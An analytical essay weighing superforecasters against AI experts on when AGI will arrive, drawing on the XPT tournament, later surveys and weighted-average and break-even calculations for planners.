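Superforecasters have an excellent record on questions that resolve within about two years, and AI experts as a group have nothing like it. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Rodriguez told Karger that this would have been a good reason to trust superforecasters before the XPT results came out. But when superforecasters turned out to rate some of the risks lower than Rodriguez did, Rodriguez was tempted to trust the experts instead. Rodriguez was right to find this reaction suspicious. Planners should decide how much weight to give each group before looking at its dates, because choosing a group after seeing its answers amounts to choosing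 an answer.

The argument about personal stake comes from a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the 2023 study. The reader argues that AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right about the danger, whereas a superforecaster has little to lose by raising an estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 2% or 3%.

This point is fair for forecasts of catastrophe but weaker for forecasts of dates. Leaders of AI companies have the clearest interest in early dates because, as 80,000 Hours notes, they want to raise money and promote their work. Most of the XPT's experts were not in that position. Superforecasters can also have a stake, since anyone who has spent years calling AI overhyped would find it embarrassing to change their mind.

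The same reader compares the long arguments in the AI debate to academic philosophy, where many arguments have plausible premises and convince their authors but not other philosophers. Another reader asks whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on every subject or only on AI. Trusting them only on AI would look like special pleading.

Distrust of long arguments is a better reason to follow superforecasters on the consequences of AI than on when capable AI will arrive. The case for AGI before 2050 can be quite short: AI has become more capable as computing power and algorithms have improved, and both are still improving. The case for explosive growth or human extinction needs several further steps, about how companies use AI, what it does, and whether anyone can stop it.

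### The case for experts

The case for giving experts more weight is that forecasting AI takes technical knowledge, that AI experts have been more accurate about AI since 2022, and that superforecasters have since moved towards earlier dates.

Karger explained to Rodriguez, without endorsing it, the argument for giving AI experts more weight because they know the field better. Superforecasters proved their skill on political questions in ordinary times. If AI is changing so quickly that only people at the frontier understand it, we may do better to defer to those people. Most of us also grow up with news about elections and wars, so outsiders have at least a rough picture of how politics works, while far fewer have a similar picture of machine learning.

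Understanding a technology and forecasting it are different skills. 80,000 Hours argues that a researcher can publish papers by specialising in one kind of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the whole field. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, published researchers expected AI to become able to write simple Python code around 2027, but it could arguably do so in 2023. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047, but only a 20% chance that it could automate every occupation by 2079. These answers are hard to reconcile, since occupations are made up of tasks.

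The accuracy record is the best argument for the experts. The four AI results that surprised both groups favour the AI experts by between 2.8 to 1 and 65 to 1, depending on how much the results overlap. The experts also forecast spending better. They expected the largest training run by 2024 to cost about $65 million, while superforecasters expected $35 million. In 2023, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the experts were looking better, partly because of a leaked figure of $63 million for GPT-4.

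In 2024, before FRI had scored the forecasts, Karger told Rodriguez that the overall results would probably be muddled and that experts might be more accurate on AI. Both predictions were right, although Karger had already seen how a couple of the questions were turning out. This is some evidence that people didn't notice the pattern only after the fact, which would be a concern because anyone who compares two groups on enough subjects will find one where the experts do better.

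The superforecasters' move towards earlier dates is a weaker reason to discount their estimates. Updating on new evidence is good forecasting, and it is the skill they are best known for. It would count against them if they kept moving in the same direction, because a forecaster who says 20% today and expects to say 30% next year should already be saying 30%. Their forecasts have mostly moved one way since 2022, which is a mild sign that they react too slowly, but experts have also raised their expectations of AI's impact.

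Experts also now give a slightly later median date for AGI than superforecasters do, whereas in 2022 they expected transformative AI sooner. Someone who defers to experts because AI has progressed quickly would therefore now get a later date than by deferring to superforecasters.

### The case for favouring neither

80,000 Hours reviews forecasts from five groups: AI company leaders, published AI researchers, Metaculus users, the XPT's superforecasters, and Samotsvety. It finds none especially reliable. The company leaders know most about the next generation of systems and have recently been among the most accurate, but were too optimistic in the past. The three groups of forecasters have shown skill at predicting near-term events, but that skill may not help them forecast a new technology decades ahead. The author gives every group some weight and relies mostly on direct arguments about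 AI.

The choice between superforecasters and Metaculus users may matter as much as the choice between superforecasters and AI experts. As of February 2026, Metaculus users gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. That is 14 years earlier than the median date superforecasters gave a few months later, a gap as large as the one between superforecasters and AI experts on advanced AI in 2022. However, the definitions differ. The Metaculus question requires some skill with robots but doesn't require AI to complete long projects.

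Some people have both forecasting skill and technical knowledge, so we don't have to choose between the two. In the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one reader tentatively prefers Samotsvety to the XPT's superforecasters, guessing that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and understood it better. But their interest in AI may have affected who took part.

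Evidence about forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead is scarce. In 2023, Tetlock and three colleagues published a study of forecasts that specialists and generalists in world politics had made in 1988 and 1997, some covering the next 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help with forecasts a generation ahead, but it doesn't always. The forecasts were made more than a decade before IARPA's contest identified the first superforecasters, so the study doesn't show how superforecasters would have done. Its findings also may not apply to AI, which changes far faster than nuclear arsenals and borders.

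The XPT will not fill this gap soon, because even the forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute can score in 2030 cover only about eight years.

Nobody has shown whether short-run forecasting skill lasts for decades, so we shouldn't conclude that it disappears. A planner who ignores both groups still has to assume something about when AI will arrive.

### Which group does Karger trust more?

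Karger never says which group he puts the most weight on, although Rodriguez promises in the introduction to the interview that listeners will find out. When Rodriguez asks, Karger sets out the case for each group and then warns against assuming that the truth lies somewhere between them.

Participants in both groups may have been unrepresentative. Three superforecasters turned down Karger's invitation to the XPT because they didn't think the risks were serious and expected the tournament to be dull. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. If so, the XPT missed people at both extremes, and superforecasters and experts in general might disagree more than the participants did.

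Rodriguez objected that people sometimes have to pick a number. The researcher Matt Clancy, for example, had studied whether the benefits of scientific progress outweigh its dangers, and the results depended heavily on whose forecasts of the dangers Clancy used. Karger thought this was the most useful thing Clancy could have found out. Karger advises working through a decision with each group's forecast. If the decision stays the same, it doesn't matter which group is right. If it changes, the planner should be less confident in it.

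Karger was talking about the risk of catastrophe, and forecasts of such rare events can also be very unstable. Most research on how to ask for forecasts concerns events with a probability between 20% and 80%. When FRI asked members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. After the same people saw a list of rare events with known probabilities, their median answer fell to one in 30 million. The probabilities of late arrival in this debate run from about 13% to 80%, so this instability should affect them much less.

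### What the weights do to the late tail

A simple way to combine the groups is a weighted average:

*P* = *w* × *S* + (1 − *w*) × *E*

Here *S* is the superforecasters' late tail, *E* is the AI experts', and *w* is the weight on superforecasters, which we can treat as the probability that they have the better picture of AI progress. Someone who starts with even odds has a *w* of 0.5. The AI results lower it to 1/(1 + 2.8), or 0.26, if we count them as one surprise, and to 1/(1 + 65), or 0.015, if we count them as four. Counting them as two surprises, which seems the most accurate, gives about 0.09.

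| Weight on superforecasters | After 2050 or never | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (superforecasters only) | 79.5% | 25.2% |
| 0.5 | 66.8% | 19.1% |
| 0.26 | 60.6% | 16.2% |
| 0.09 | 56.3% | 14.1% |
| 0.015 | 54.4% | 13.2% |
| 0 (AI experts only) | 54% | 13% |

On these 2022 figures, the chance that AGI arrives after 2050 or never stays above one half however a planner weights the two groups. The choice of group therefore makes no difference to a planner who only needs to know whether AGI is more likely than not to arrive by 2050.

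In the table, the superforecasters' probability that AGI will arrive after 2100 or never is almost twice the AI experts'. If a project is useful only in that case, its expected benefit is that probability multiplied by the benefit it would then bring, so the expected benefit is also almost twice as high on the superforecasters' figures.

The low weights assume that being better at forecasting test scores over three years makes someone equally better at forecasting AGI over several decades. A planner who doubts this can discount the evidence:

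*w* = 1 / (1 + *R*^*k*)

Here *R* is the ratio in favour of the AI experts, and *k* ranges from 0, if none of their advantage carries over to long-range forecasts, to 1, if all of it does. With *R* = 10 and *k* = 0.5, the weight on superforecasters is 0.24. The probability that transformative AI arrives after 2050 is then about 60%, and the probability that it arrives after 2100 is about 16%.

No one knows the right value of *k*. But the short-run record and the evidence from world politics both give at least some reason to favour specialists, so a weight on superforecasters between 0.1 and 0.5 seems reasonable for the 2022 forecasts. Using a weight of 0.015 would mean trusting four related results far too much.

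### Why reweighting old forecasts isn't enough

Any weighted average of the two forecasts gives at least a 54% chance of arrival after 2050, because 54% is the lower of the two. But AI has exceeded both groups' expectations. If both were too cautious in 2022, even giving all the weight to the less cautious group would correct only part of the error.

The same evidence that changes how much we trust each group should also change what each group forecasts. Imagine that superforecasters had two possibilities in mind in 2022. They gave a 10% chance to fast progress, in which case AGI had a 30% chance of arriving after 2050 or never. They gave a 90% chance to slow progress, in which case the late tail was 85%. Their overall late tail would be the actual 79.5%:

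0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 85% = 79.5%

Now say the results since 2022 were nine times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress. The two possibilities become equally likely, and the superforecasters' own late tail drops:

0.50 × 30% + 0.50 × 85% = 57.5%

The numbers behind the 79.5% are invented, but they show how large this effect can be. The superforecasters' late tail falls by 22 points with no change in how much we trust them, whereas cutting their weight from 0.5 to 0.015 lowers the average by only 12 points.

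The correct calculation therefore uses the new weights and the new forecasts together:

*P* = new *w* × new *S* + (1 − new *w*) × new *E*

The same results can be used to weight the two groups and to update their forecasts without counting the evidence twice. The weights depend on which group's view was more accurate, and the new forecasts depend on what each view implies given those results.

The best way to get new forecasts is to ask the groups again, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in spring 2026. Both groups gave a 20% chance that AGI would not arrive before 2100, so giving one group more weight doesn't change that estimate. The experts gave a 60% chance that AGI would arrive after 2050 or never. The superforecasters' estimate works out to about 56%, assuming their forecasts spread out after the median in the same way as the experts'. Any weighted average is therefore between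 about 56% and 60%.

LEAP's experts give late arrival a higher probability than the XPT's experts did in 2022, probably because LEAP surveys a broader group and uses a stricter definition of AGI. Because the groups differ, we shouldn't assume that LEAP's experts share the XPT experts' better record on AI.

The two groups can also agree and still be wrong. In the same 2026 survey, both expected METR's time horizons to grow much more slowly than they have since, and changing how much weight each group gets can't correct an error they share. A planner who cares about when AI becomes capable should treat 56% to 60% as more likely too high than too low.

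### Which event would ruin the plan?

Some plans lose their value once AI can do certain work, while others keep it until AI transforms the economy, which could happen much later or not at all. Using late-arrival estimates for the wrong event can do more damage to a plan than trusting the wrong group of forecasters.

Take a foundation that wants to train people to decipher ancient texts, a project that will be worthless if AI can do the job better by 2070. A pension fund, meanwhile, is considering an investment plan that works only if the economy grows at ordinary rates until 2070. Each plan costs $70 million and returns $100 million if it succeeds (ignoring interest). These are the late tails from the XPT and FRI's follow-up survey:

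| Chance that the event has not happened by 2070 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI | about 58% | about 38% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year | 96% | 85% |

The foundation should use the first row, where the expected return is $58 million or $38 million depending on the group, and turn the project down in both cases. The pension fund should use the second row, where the expected return is $96 million or $85 million, and go ahead in both cases. Each would make the wrong decision if it used the other's row, whichever group it trusted.

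The foundation also has to check what "AGI" means. The late-arrival probabilities from FRI's survey, 87% and 80%, are for AI that can fully replace human labour. AI could learn to read ancient texts long before it could replace every worker, so a foundation that funded the project because of those probabilities would probably waste its money.

The choice of group matters only for plans whose cost falls between the two forecasts. If the ancient texts project cost $50 million, it would be worth funding on the superforecasters' figures but not on the AI experts'. Karger's test would flag this as an uncertain decision. We can take the test a step further and ask how much weight on superforecasters would justify the project:

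break-even *w* = (cost as a share of the return − *E*) / (*S* − *E*) = (0.50 − 0.38) / (0.58 − 0.38) = 0.6

The foundation only needs to judge whether the weight is above or below 0.6. AI has progressed faster than superforecasters expected, so the weight should be below 0.6, and the foundation should keep its money.

More recent forecasts also separate capable AI from a transformed economy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and economists about the United States between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked everyone to consider a "rapid" scenario in which, by the end of 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability.

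| Median forecast of annual US growth, 2045–2049 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no assumption about AI | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030 | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.5% |

At 5.3% a year an economy doubles in about 13 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. That would be a large change, but it is far below 15% growth. Even assuming rapid progress, the AI experts typically gave only a 10% chance of growth above 9.3%. The economists' most common explanation was that new technology takes a long time to spread, as electricity and personal computers did. Even a pension fund that was certain very capable AI would arrive by 2030 would find little support in these forecasts for expecting explosive growth by mid-century.

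These figures are for American growth averaged over five years, so they don't rule out a single year of much faster growth worldwide. The sample may also be unusual, since Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and used answers from 121.

They also found that people within each group disagreed with each other much more than the groups did. So a planner who consults one or two members of a group could easily hear an estimate further from that group's median than the other group's median is. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different views of what highly capable AI would do, not how fast AI would improve.

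Plans that depend on jobs need their own late-arrival estimate. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all paralegals and clerical workers by 2030, yet superforecasters still expected white-collar workers to make up 16% of the American labour force in 2050, down from 20.4% in 2025. They also expected the labour force to shrink from 62.6% of adults to 54.6%. Multiplying these medians gives a fall in the share of adults in white-collar work from about 12.8% to 8.7%, or roughly a third. On these forecasts, a college that trains office workers would lose many of its students, but it would be a mistake to close the course as soon as AI could do the work.
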